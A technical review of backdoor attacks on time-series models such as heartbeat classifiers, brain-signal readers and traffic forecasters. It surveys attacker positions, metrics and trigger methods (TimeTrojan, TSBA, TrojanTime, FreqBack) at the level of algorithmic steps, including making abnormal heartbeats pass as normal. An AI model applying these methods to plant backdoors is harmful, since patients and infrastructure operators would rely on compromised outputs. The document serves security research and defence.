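# Backdoors in time-series, sensor and forecasting models

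## Background: how a backdoor gets into a model that reads signals

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives the output the attacker chose; otherwise it works about as well as a clean model. Researchers first showed this on images, and most of the literature is still about images and text, but attackers can also put backdoors in models that read measured signals, such as heart and brain recordings, traffic counts, power demand and spacecraft telemetry.

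### Signals and the models that read them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the temperature outside a kitchen window every ten minutes. When several instruments record at once, each produces one channel. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), holds 48 recordings of about half an hour from 47 people. Each recording has two channels with 360 samples per second, or roughly 650,000 numbers per channel.

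Software usually cuts a time series into windows, which are stretches of consecutive time steps, and the model processes one window at a time. For a heartbeat model, a window might hold a single beat.

A classifier puts each window into one of a fixed set of classes, as a fitness watch does when it labels the last few seconds as walking. A forecaster uses a window of past values to predict a window of future ones, as a navigation app does when it predicts traffic on a road over the next hour. The number of future time steps it predicts is called the horizon. An anomaly detector flags stretches that do not fit the usual pattern, as a water company's monitor does when it raises an alarm about unusual night-time flow in a pipe.

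Forecasters are unusual in that their training examples overlap. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) write the data as a table with T time steps and C channels, and the forecaster as a function from a window of L_in × C past values to one of L_out × C future values. The training examples come from sliding this pair of windows along the table. With 12 steps in and 12 steps out, sliding one step at a time, almost every time step belongs to 24 training examples, twelve times as past and twelve times as future. Altering a few consecutive values therefore changes dozens of examples, many of which contain only some of the altered values.

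### A backdoor in a heartbeat classifier

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) used an ECG classifier that sorts heartbeats into types such as normal, paced, premature ventricular contraction and ventricular escape. Suppose an attacker wants abnormal beats to pass as normal on demand, and the training set holds 1,000 beats.

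The attacker adds the same small wave-like blip to 50 abnormal beats and changes their labels to "normal". "Normal" is now the target label, and the poisoning rate, the share of training data the attacker altered, is 5%. Ordinary training then adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the labelled examples. The 950 unaltered beats push the weights towards reading heartbeats correctly. The 50 altered beats have little in common except the blip and the label, so the easiest way to fit them is to associate the blip with "normal". When the classifier is in use, the attacker adds the blip to a patient's signal, and the classifier labels an abnormal beat as normal. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this outcome by altering a finished model instead of poisoning its training data. Their model classified paced and ventricular escape beats with the trigger as normal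 with high confidence, while still classifying normal beats and premature contractions without it correctly.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains how one network can both classify inputs and detect a trigger. It first describes two networks side by side, one that classifies the input and one that only detects the trigger, with a last layer where the second can override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture. But a single network with enough weights can perform both functions, and training on altered examples finds weights that do so.

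The blip is a fixed trigger, identical for every input. Other attacks use sample-specific triggers, computing a new pattern for each input. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) train a second network to produce these patterns. Forecasting has no label to change, so the attacker overwrites the training values just after the trigger with a target pattern, the future they want the model to predict. An attacker targeting an anomaly detector usually wants it to raise no alarm.

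### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example also makes a model fail on an altered input, but the attacker doesn't interfere with training. They search for a small disturbance that causes an honestly trained model to make an error. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. In practice, a backdoor takes less effort to use at the moment of attack, because the attacker has already chosen the pattern and can choose a convenient one. Without a backdoor, the attacker must find a disturbance that works, often a new one for each signal.

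Ordinary poisoning also changes the training data but has no trigger. An attacker might mislabel examples, which makes the model worse for everybody. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning. It distinguishes this from targeted poisoning, which also has no trigger but changes the output for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in NIST's survey that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. A backdoored heartbeat classifier therefore does nothing harmful until someone gets the trigger into a patient's signal.

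Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of poisoning on small images. When they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. When they instead stamped a small white square on 20% of the images and relabelled those as zeros, accuracy was still 89.8%, and the model classified 98.8% of other digits as zeros when they carried the square. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, draws the same contrast for brain-computer interfaces. The contrast does not always hold. Khan and Abusager's random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy from 20% wrong labels, so ordinary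 poisoning can also be hard to notice, and one of their backdoored models lost 3.3 points on pictures of clothing.

### Where the attacker stands

Jiang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control some of the training data, the whole training process, or a model someone else has already trained.

An attacker who can only alter some of the training data has the least access, and this is probably the most plausible case for signals. The attacker never touches the model and may not know what kind it is. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed on face recognition that about 50 altered samples in a training set of around 600,000 made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Signal researchers rely heavily on shared datasets, and *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng,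 Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker could publish a poisoned set of brain recordings and wait for people to download it. Users often have to register to download such data, so the attacker could also learn who took it. Few users look at the raw traces, which are hard to judge by eye anyway. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) likewise assumes, for forecasting, that the attacker prepares the dataset and the victim trains a private traffic, power or finance model on it.

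Regular retraining gives this attacker more than one chance. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasters of spacecraft telemetry that operators must keep retraining as the space environment and the mission phase change. An adversary could fake the telemetry, alter it in transit or change it on a server, and the next update would learn from it. NIST raises a similar concern about detectors that monitor industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on operating data because the plants' signals drift. The attack NIST cites is ordinary poisoning, with no trigger. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector misses the real attack later.

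An attacker who controls training and hands over the finished model has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold. The firm may add altered examples, change the learning settings, or set weights by hand. The backdoored network passes the check because the customer's held-out data does not contain the trigger. A model that a user downloads and then adapts carries the same risk. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs and retrained it on Swedish ones. The new classifier still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

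People now commonly download pretrained forecasting models. Hugging Face's *Chronos-2* page offers a 120-million-parameter model for "zero-shot" use, meaning it can forecast new series without further training. Nothing suggests that this model has a backdoor. But anyone who uses a downloaded model without retraining it also gets any backdoor in its weights, which retraining might have weakened.

The remaining attacker tampers with a model after someone else has trained it, for instance in a repository. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed weights directly, without poisoned data, and report attack success rates above 96% across four datasets and four architectures. Such a model is hard to spot from outside. Wang and colleagues note that public platforms hold many variants of the same network, and that their altered version has the same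 structure as the original but different parameter values.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, attacked time-series classifiers from this position, without access to the original training data. They altered unrelated signals until the classifier assigned each one to a chosen class, which produced a substitute training set covering every class. They then added a trigger to copies of these signals and continued training, so that the classifier gave the copies the target label while its outputs for signals without the trigger stayed close to the original ones. Over eight datasets and four networks, the best compromise between attack success and ordinary accuracy was a fixed trigger that worked on 86.3% of signals and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 73.9%. A careful user with their own test data might well reject a model that had lost about eight points. Dong and colleagues describe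 their attacker as changing only a few parameters, but the procedure takes 1,000 further rounds of training, which is closer to controlling training than to a quick edit.

### Measuring an attack

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it puts in the target class. Suppose the heartbeat classifier gets 960 of 1,000 untouched test beats right, for a clean accuracy of 96%. If 200 of those beats are abnormal and it classifies 188 of them as normal when the blip is added, its attack success rate is 94%.

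The second calculation has to exclude the normal beats. If the attacker added the blip to all 1,000 beats and counted every "normal" result, the 800 beats that really were normal would raise the rate to almost 99%, and even a classifier with no backdoor would score around 80%. Meng and colleagues avoid this by testing only on recordings whose true class is not the target. They also test the trigger on models trained without it. For one network and one dataset, the trigger sent 28% of recordings to the target class before poisoning and 98.7% after, and only the difference is due to the backdoor.

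Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, Dong and colleagues' fixed trigger worked every time on one network while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%, so the attack succeeded. On another network, three different triggers also worked every time, but clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 58.4% in all three cases. The repeated figure suggests that the network collapsed and gave the target label to nearly every beat, with or without a trigger.

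Forecasting models need different measures because they output numbers. Clean error (MAE_C) is the mean absolute error on untouched inputs, which is the average distance between the forecast and what really happened. Triggered error (MAE_A or MAE_P) is the mean absolute difference between the forecast for a triggered input and the target pattern.

Suppose a road sensor will count 100, 104 and 98 cars over the next three time steps, and the model predicts 97, 106 and 99. The predictions are off by 3, 2 and 1, so the clean error, which is their average, is 2. The attacker wants the model to predict a growing jam of 100, 140 and 180 cars. With the trigger in the input, it predicts 104, 131 and 175, which differ from the attacker's pattern by 6 on average. This is the triggered error. A model without a backdoor would still predict about 97, 106 and 99, and its triggered error would be about 39.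 A low triggered error therefore means a strong attack.

If the target pattern were 101, 105 and 100, which is nearly what the road was going to do anyway, the honest forecast of 97, 106 and 99 would have a triggered error of 2. That is lower than the successful attack's error, even though there is no backdoor. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *BACKTIME*. To find the moments in a series that are easiest to attack, they measure a clean model against the same target pattern and use the gap between its error and the attacked model's. On one traffic dataset, a cleanly trained forecaster missed the target pattern by 28.6 on average. A forecaster poisoned with random triggers missed it by 29.3, so that attack achieved nothing. Their own triggers reduced the error to 20.8, close to the same model's clean error of 21.2, so the model followed the attacker's pattern about as closely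 as it followed the real traffic.

Errors of this kind are measured in the units of the data. The average clean error in Lin and colleagues' experiments ranges from about 1 on electricity-transformer readings to 24 on traffic, so comparisons across datasets are not very informative. Nguyen and colleagues call it a "false win" when a defence raises the triggered error mainly by making every forecast worse. One filter they tested raised triggered error from 17.8 to 19.2, but it also raised clean error from 17.6 to 19.2.

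Poisoning rates for forecasting models have two parts, the share of time steps and the share of channels. Lin and colleagues' standard setting is 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. For each chosen time step, they write in a four-step trigger and a seven-step target pattern, so the share of altered values in those channels can be well above 3%.

### From images to forecasts

Gu and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on image classifiers in August 2017, and that December Chen and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone was enough to plant a backdoor. Attacks on signal models followed in 2020. In January, Wang and colleagues targeted a heartbeat classifier, and in November, Meng and colleagues targeted a model that reads brain recordings. Signal classifiers were attacked before forecasters because, as *Mind the Intention* (2026) explains, classifying a time series is formally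 close to classifying an image. Jiang and colleagues note that the heartbeat attack converted the signals to images and applied image methods to them. *Mind the Intention* and *BadTime* (2025) both credit Lin and colleagues with the first backdoor in a forecasting model, in 2024, though *Mind the Intention* adds that an earlier poisoning scheme, designed to raise costs, already closely resembled one.

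## Trigger waveforms for time-series classifiers

Time-series classifiers learn simple triggers, such as a burst of spikes, unreliably, even though a few altered pixels are often enough to serve as a trigger in images. Later attacks therefore compute the waveform or put more effort into getting the network to learn it, and they usually use the classifier under attack to do so.

### Patterns copied from images

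Jiang and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues' attack reaches a 99% success rate on handwritten digits with a small checkerboard as the trigger and 10% of the training images poisoned. Jiang and colleagues built three rough equivalents of this trigger for signals and tested them on 13 public datasets, including heartbeats, hand gestures and the electricity use of household devices, again poisoning 10% of the training data. They used three kinds of network per dataset, for a total of 39 experiments.

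The first trigger is a block of spikes that covers the first 5% of the signal and jumps between its highest and lowest values. The second places the same spikes at the signal's natural peaks or troughs. The third is a repeating wave along the whole signal, at 10% of its amplitude, which imitates the interference that mains electricity leaves in ECG recordings.

The spikes at the start had attack success rates between 42.5% and 62.4%. Moving them onto the peaks raised the success rate by only 1.6 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.5 points. The hum had higher success rates, from 64% to 81%.

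Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to how little room a signal has for a trigger. A digit image has 784 pixels, while one beat in ECG5000 has 140 values, each heavily dependent on its neighbours. They also suspect that the signal's own peaks mask the spikes. This is plausible for an ECG, where every beat already contains a sharp spike and a second one of the same height would not stand out. They conclude that a good trigger should change smoothly over the whole signal, which is consistent with the hum's better results.

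Some of these success rates are hard to interpret. Eight of the 13 datasets have only two classes, and on one of them, which separates kicks from punches, the clean networks were right only 51% to 54% of the time. A success rate of 55% means little when the network is nearly guessing, and Jiang and colleagues report no test on clean models, whereas Meng and colleagues do. The eight-class gesture dataset, UWave, is more informative. Clean networks classified 84% to 93% of its gestures correctly, so they can't have put many in any one wrong class, and the spikes' success rates of 42% to 46% must come mostly from a backdoor that works on some inputs.

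Fixed patterns can also work much better than this. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) overwrote 15 consecutive time steps with a fixed stretch of noise for each target label. They poisoned half of their training data, far more than Jiang and colleagues allowed. On recordings of household devices, the pattern worked on about 98% of inputs for four networks and on 39% for a fifth, an average of 86.4%. That was its highest average on any dataset. The lowest was 44.8% on UWave, where it also lowered clean accuracy from 78.6% to 60.5%.

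On smartwatch recordings of racket sports, the same pattern succeeded on 90.9% of the training examples but only 71.5% of the test examples. Part of the problem seems to be that the networks memorised many of the triggered examples without fully learning the pattern they had in common.

### TimeTrojan: searching for the trigger

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, also started from the failure of borrowed patterns. Their attack, TimeTrojan, uses constrained multi-objective optimisation to search, within set limits, for a trigger that is both strongly linked to the target label and hard to notice. These goals conflict because a larger change is easier for a network to learn and for a person to see.

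*BadTime* describes the search as having two stages. The first chooses where to place the trigger. It computes a saliency map, which measures how strongly a small change at each time step would affect the classifier's score for the target class, and selects the most sensitive time steps.

The second stage finds the values to put there using differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate triggers and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. A variant of TimeTrojan instead uses the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation and shifts each value in whichever direction raises the score for the target class.

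The best trigger depends on the classifier's weights, but training on triggered examples changes those weights, so the initial trigger may no longer be the best one. Ding and colleagues therefore solve the problem iteratively. When Huang and colleagues re-ran the attack, they generated triggers against the current classifier, then trained the classifier on them until it converged, and ran this cycle three times.

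Ding and colleagues tested TimeTrojan on six classifiers and six datasets and report a success rate of 100% in most cases, with no effect on clean accuracy. Later tests mostly confirm the high success rates but show that clean accuracy can fall. In Huang and colleagues' tests on three small datasets, the version of TimeTrojan that uses differential evolution averaged success rates of 100%, 89.5% and 95.7%. On the first dataset, greenhouse gas measurements, no network lost more than four points of clean accuracy. On the racket sports data, average clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 76.1%, and for a plain convolutional network it fell from 82.0% to 52.5%. That test set has only 61 recordings, so a drop of a few points could be chance, but a drop of 30 points could not. Three of the people who ran these tests had also worked on TimeTrojan, so they presumably ran it correctly.

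*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that TimeTrojan caused larger losses of clean accuracy when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Over three datasets, the differential evolution variant succeeded on 96% to 98% of inputs and reduced clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points. The variant that needs less computation succeeded on 76% to 87% and reduced it by 11 to 14 points. The paper's own attack, TSBA, succeeded on 94% to 98.7% and reduced it by less than three points. A user with reliable test data would probably notice a loss of 13 points, so TimeTrojan looks less stealthy than its inventors report. Jiang and colleagues were not neutral, since they were comparing TimeTrojan with their own attack, but the losses Huang and colleagues measured support the same conclusion.

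### TSBA: training a trigger generator

Jiang and colleagues proposed TSBA (Time Series Backdoor Attack) in 2022 alongside the simple patterns. A second network, the generator, reads each signal and outputs a sample-specific trigger, a waveform of the same length that the attacker adds to the signal.

Training starts with the classifier alone. It learns from clean data for 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because a classifier that has learned nothing yet cannot tell the generator which waveforms would be useful. The attacker then picks 10% of the training signals at random, and from then on trains the two networks in turn. Write f for the classifier, g for the generator, G(x) for the signal x with its trigger added, and y_t for the target label. Each round has three steps:

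1. Hold f fixed and adjust g to reduce the classification error between f(G(x)) and y_t on the chosen signals. The generator gets better at pushing this particular classifier towards the target label.
2. Use the new g to make a fresh trigger for each chosen signal, and label the results y_t.
3. Hold g fixed and train f on the original data together with the triggered signals. The classifier keeps its ordinary skill and also gets better at recognising the generator's triggers.

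The triggers change from round to round. This is the main difference from the image attacks, where the attacker fixes the trigger before training. Jiang and colleagues train the networks together because, they argue, clean signals tend to overwhelm a weak trigger, so the trigger and the classifier's sensitivity to it have to grow together.

At every step the algorithm clips the trigger to 10% of the signal's amplitude. In a heartbeat recording that spans 2 millivolts from its lowest to its highest value, the trigger can move each point by at most 0.2 millivolts, and in practice it moves most points much less.

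Jiang and colleagues describe TSBA as using a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is normally trained to distinguish the first one's output from real data. Their published algorithm has no such second network. The generator is trained only to produce triggers that get the target label, and the classifier is trained toward the same result. Training doesn't reward triggers for looking natural, so any stealth comes from the clipping and from the smooth shapes that the generator happens to produce.

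They tested two settings that differ in who trains the final classifier. In the first, the attacker trains it and hands it over, keeping the generator to use later. In the second, the attacker uses the generator only to poison 10% of a dataset, and the victim trains a classifier on that dataset as usual. The averages below are calculated from their results for each network and cover all 39 experiments.

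| Trigger | Who trains the final classifier | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at the start | attacker, by ordinary training | 52.2% | 6.0 |
| Hum | attacker, by ordinary training | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| TSBA | attacker, together with the generator | 99.1% | 2.4 |
| TSBA | victim | 81.6% | 4.9 |
| TSBA, universal generator | victim | 80.1% | 3.0 |

When the attacker trained the classifier, TSBA's attack success rate was 100% in 19 of the 39 experiments and never fell below 94%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.45 points on single-channel datasets and 2.25 points on multi-channel ones.

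When the victim, rather than the attacker, trains the classifier, the success rate drops by about 17 points and the loss in clean accuracy doubles. Jiang and colleagues found the larger accuracy loss surprising, since this attacker interferes less. They guess that it happens because the victim's training set has only the triggered version of each poisoned signal, while the attacker's has both versions. Seeing both may help a network attribute the target label to the trigger alone. The success rate probably also drops because the generator tuned its triggers to the classifier it trained with, while the victim trains a new one from scratch.

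In this second setting, a generator gains less than eight points over the hum, which needs no training. On the kicks and punches data, the hum did slightly better on two of the three networks. An attacker who can only poison data might reasonably choose the hum if a success rate of three in four is acceptable. The hum is easier to see, though, because it leaves a sawtooth along the entire signal.

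TSBA did better in the 2024 comparison, where the victim-trained version succeeded on 94.1% of UWave gestures, compared with 69% to 77% in 2022. The two sets of results are probably not comparable, because the 2024 test used a different network and its clean accuracies also differ. On a dataset of spoken Arabic digits, for instance, clean accuracy was 86.2% in 2024 and between 94% and 99.6% in 2022. In Huang and colleagues' re-test, TSBA did well with a single target label but mostly failed when each input had its own randomly chosen label.

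### One generator for many datasets

The generator described so far has to be retrained for each new kind of signal. Jiang and colleagues also trained a universal generator, with one more layer, on ten other datasets merged into one. In each round they drew random signals from the mixture, picked a random target class, and ran the TSBA training. Changing the target each time should keep the generator from settling on a waveform that suits only one kind of signal. For data with several channels, they applied the generator to each channel separately.

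Jiang and colleagues then used the generator, without further training, to poison 10% of each of the 13 original datasets, none of which it had seen. They claim a 70% success rate in their introduction, but their detailed results are higher, ranging from 68.6% on UWave to 92% on a dataset of bird and chicken outlines. The average is about 80%, less than two percentage points below that of generators trained for each dataset.

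So the special training adds little when the victim trains the classifier. This supports the view that the generator's triggers lose much of their fit to one classifier when someone else trains another. It also makes the attack less work, because an attacker could prepare a generator once and use it on any signal dataset they can alter, though they would still have to alter a tenth of the data.

### TrojanTime: a backdoor without the training data

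TrojanTime, an attack by Dong and colleagues that is unrelated to TimeTrojan, targets a model that has already been trained. It reuses existing triggers, namely Jiang and colleagues' fixed and random spikes and a hum at three wavelengths. Dong and colleagues worked on the training rather than on new triggers.

An attacker without the original data could add the trigger to unrelated signals and continue training the model on the versions with and without it, but Dong and colleagues show that this works poorly. The model puts the unrelated signals into only a few of its classes, so it never learns to connect the trigger with the target label for inputs from the other classes. The extra training also makes the model less accurate on real signals.

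They therefore alter the unrelated signals first, to build a pseudo-dataset that covers every class. They resize each signal to the length the model expects and then, for each class in turn, change it in 50 small steps that raise the model's score for that class. They don't limit the total change, because nobody will look at the results. With five classes, one unrelated signal becomes up to five training examples.

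The loss for the continued training has two equally weighted parts. The first penalises differences between the model's raw class scores for a pseudo-signal and the original model's scores for the same signal. The second penalises any prediction other than the target label when the pseudo-signal carries the trigger.

Dong and colleagues also freeze the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network using averages and spreads recorded in training. If these layers kept updating, they would adapt to the pseudo-signals and handle real signals wrongly. In a test with the fixed trigger on the InceptionTime network, unfreezing them cut the success rate on ECG5000 from 100% to 19.6%, and clean accuracy on a small dataset of coffee samples from 92.9% to 53.6%.

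The results vary widely around the averages. With the fixed trigger, 14 of the 32 combinations of network and dataset had a success rate of at least 90% and lost no more than five points of clean accuracy. Four of these 14 come from a dataset of earthquake readings and are probably not evidence of a working backdoor. All four networks ended with a clean accuracy of exactly 74.8%, so they had probably collapsed into giving every recording the same label, as one network seems to have done on ECG5000. A collapse hardly lowers accuracy on the earthquake data, because the clean networks scored only 71% to 77%.

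That leaves ten good results out of 28. InceptionTime has five, a temporal convolutional network has three, and LSTMFCN and MACNN have one each. MACNN failed most clearly on TwoPatterns, a synthetic dataset, where all five triggers reached 100% attack success but clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9%. The fixed trigger didn't produce a working backdoor in any of the other networks on that dataset either. The temporal convolutional network kept an accuracy of 99.8%, but the trigger worked on only 10% of inputs.

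The outcome can also change from one run to the next. In Dong and colleagues' main results, LSTMFCN with the fixed trigger kept 100% clean accuracy on the coffee data and the attack succeeded 84.6% of the time. In their test of the method's three components, the same combination kept only 46.4% clean accuracy, and removing any one component made it more accurate. Some instability is expected because the coffee dataset is tiny, but an attacker without the victim's data could not check which kind of result they had got.

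Dong and colleagues' ranking of the triggers is the reverse of Jiang and colleagues'. Their fixed and random spikes succeeded on 86.3% and 90.3% of inputs, while the three hums succeeded on 66% to 67% and reduced clean accuracy more than the fixed spikes did. They attribute this to classifiers being very sensitive to changes in a signal's frequencies, which change more when a stretch of the signal is overwritten than when a faint hum is added. The amount of poisoning may also matter. In their published algorithm, every pseudo-signal has a triggered copy, so the network is trained on about as many signals with the spikes as without them. Huang and colleagues, who also got high success rates from a fixed pattern on some datasets, poisoned half of their data. Jiang and colleagues poisoned a tenth of theirs, which would most reduce the success of patterns that are hard to learn.

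### What the attacker has to have

All three attacks need access to a classifier's internals. TimeTrojan uses this access to find the sensitive time steps, TSBA to train its generator, and TrojanTime to make its pseudo-signals. Only TrojanTime requires the classifier to be the victim's own model, and its attacker must also be able to replace that model with the altered version. If the victim does the training, a TSBA attacker has to use their own classifier. Jiang and colleagues allow this attacker to know which architecture the victim will use, but someone poisoning a public dataset might not know this.

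The attacks differ in how much of the original data they need. TrojanTime needs none. TSBA normally uses the training set both to train its trigger generator and to carry the triggers, and with the universal generator it still needs the set for the second purpose. TimeTrojan has been tested only by poisoning training data, at rates from 10% to 50%.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must do once the model is in use. TrojanTime's trigger is a stored waveform that works on any input, so the attacker only has to add it. TSBA's generator needs a complete window to produce the trigger for that window. This works if the attacker can change a recording in a file or on its way to a server. To alter a live signal, the generator would need values that the sensor has not measured yet.

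## Triggers designed in the frequency domain

FreqBack (Huang et al., 2025) builds its trigger from waves, favouring the frequencies that most disturb the classifier under attack. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks do badly because they disturb the wrong frequencies. FreqBack is fast and very successful, but their own results suggest that choosing the right frequencies adds little to its success.

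### A window as a sum of waves

Any window of T evenly spaced samples is a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles in the window. The slowest completes none and is simply a constant level. The fastest completes T/2 and goes up and down at every step. The discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the window contains. For samples x_0 to x_{T−1}, it gives one number for each frequency k from 0 to T−1:

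F_k = Σ_t x_t · e^(−2πikt/T)

The inverse transform rebuilds the window from these numbers:

x_t = (1/T) Σ_k F_k · e^(2πikt/T)

Each F_k is a complex number, whose size determines the wave's height and whose angle determines where in its cycle the wave starts. In a measured signal, F_{T−k} mirrors F_k, and the two together describe one wave of height 2|F_k|/T. Low frequencies therefore sit at both ends of the list and high ones in the middle. (The formulas that Huang and colleagues print divide by T² in both directions and have a minus sign in both exponents. They would not give the original signal back, so this is probably a misprint.)

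The eight samples in the first row of this table are the sum of a constant level of 10, a wave of height 4 that completes two cycles, and a wave of height 1 that alternates at every step. Their transform has F_0 = 80, F_2 = F_6 = 16 and F_4 = 8, and is zero everywhere else. In this example, an attacker changes only F_3 and its mirror F_5, from 0 to 2.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
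|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Ripple | +0.5 | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.5 | +0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Altered | 15.5 | 8.65 | 7 | 9.35 | 14.5 | 9.35 | 7 | 8.65 |

The change at one frequency becomes a ripple across the whole window, and no sample moves by more than 0.5. Conversely, raising a single sample by 0.5 changes each of the eight F values by an amount of magnitude 0.5. A sudden spike or a short block of noise therefore disturbs many frequencies, whereas the hum in Jiang and colleagues' experiments is concentrated in a few.

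Researchers began studying image backdoors in the frequency domain in 2021. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that existing triggers left strong traces at high frequencies, where natural images contain little. They trained a detector that caught 98.5% of triggered images, and also designed smoother triggers without these traces. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, measured which frequencies most disturbed a clean network and put the trigger there. Without this measurement, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, made a small fixed change at one middle and one high frequency. The change spread thinly over the image, and the attack succeeded on 98.78% of images on average.

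### The frequency heatmap

Huang and colleagues borrowed their measurement from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), which mapped how image classifiers react to noise at each frequency. To adapt it to signals, they make a ripple U_k for each frequency k, as in the example above, and add it to every window in the training set. The model's sensitivity at that frequency is the average rise in its loss:

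S_k = (1/N) Σ [ℓ(f(X + λU_k), y) − ℓ(f(X), y)]

Here f is the model, X is a window, y is its correct label, N is the number of windows, and λ sets the size of the ripple. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a ripple lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so this window contributes 0.4 to the average. Computing this average for every frequency and channel gives the frequency heatmap. For UWave, whose 352 training gestures have 315 time steps and three channels, the heatmap requires running the model on about 333,000 altered windows, which takes a few seconds on a graphics card.

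The published algorithm gives every ripple its peak at the first time step. A model might react differently to the same ripple shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and the heatmap would not show this. The heatmap also measures how easily a disturbance pushes the model away from the correct class, whereas an attacker wants to push it towards a particular wrong one.

On smartwatch recordings of racket sports, the two recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps, were most sensitive to low frequencies. The convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the signal, and a network with self-attention, which weighs time steps against each other, were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends strongly on the type of network.

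Research on images broadly supports this but suggests that architecture is not the only factor. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that convolutional networks had hundreds of sensitive wave patterns, while plain multilayer networks mostly had none. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that sensitivity also depended on the dataset and the training method, and that a penalty added during training could change it. Two networks of the same type may therefore have different heatmaps.

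### How FreqBack makes a trigger

Huang and colleagues compared the recurrent network's heatmap with the frequencies that three earlier attacks disturbed on the same racket sports data. A fixed block of noise and a gradient-based attack mostly disturbed middle frequencies, and TSBA's triggers disturbed middle and high ones. All three largely missed the low frequencies the network was sensitive to. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch the root cause of the attacks' poor results and designed FreqBack to remove it.

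FreqBack searches for the trigger's Fourier coefficients, p, and converts them into a waveform that the attacker adds to the signal. The search minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The first is the model's loss when it reads the triggered signal and the correct answer is taken to be the target label. It makes the trigger work.
2. The second is the squared distance between p and the heatmap S, averaged over the channels. It draws the trigger towards the sensitive frequencies.
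3. The third is the squared size of p plus the squared size of the waveform. It keeps the trigger small.

The two halves of the third term measure the same thing. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared coefficients equals T times the sum of the squared samples, so penalising both is the same as penalising one of them a little more heavily. The second term compares a rise in loss with the strength of a wave, and only the weight the attacker puts on the term makes these different kinds of quantity comparable. With Huang and colleagues' weights and a single channel, the second and third terms alone would produce a trigger about three quarters as strong as the heatmap at every frequency, and the first term then changes that trigger.

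Huang and colleagues run FreqBack in the same three-round cycle as TimeTrojan. The attacker starts with a cleanly trained classifier and, in each round, re-estimates the heatmap, makes triggers against the current classifier and then trains the classifier on them. As in the other tests, half of the training data carries triggers, which Huang and colleagues describe as an ideal scenario for an attacker.

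The triggers are sample-specific, so at inference the attacker has to rerun the search against the trained model for each signal.

### Results and running times

Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on five networks and eight datasets, which cover gestures, epilepsy-related movements, eye states in brain recordings, household devices, greenhouse gases, stock prices, racket sports and a synthetic signal. They mostly gave each poisoned signal its own target label, drawn at random from the wrong classes. In a second set of tests, all poisoned signals shared one target label. The averages below are calculated from their results and weight each dataset equally. PGD (projected gradient descent), the gradient-based attack, moves a signal towards the target label in many small steps while keeping the total change under a fixed limit.

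| Attack | Target label | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block of noise | random | 70.5% | 10.1 |
| PGD | random | 81.8% | 5.0 |
| TSBA | random | 33.9% | 8.8 |
| FreqBack | random | 95.8% | 1.2 |
| TSBA | shared | 95.6% | 5.6 |
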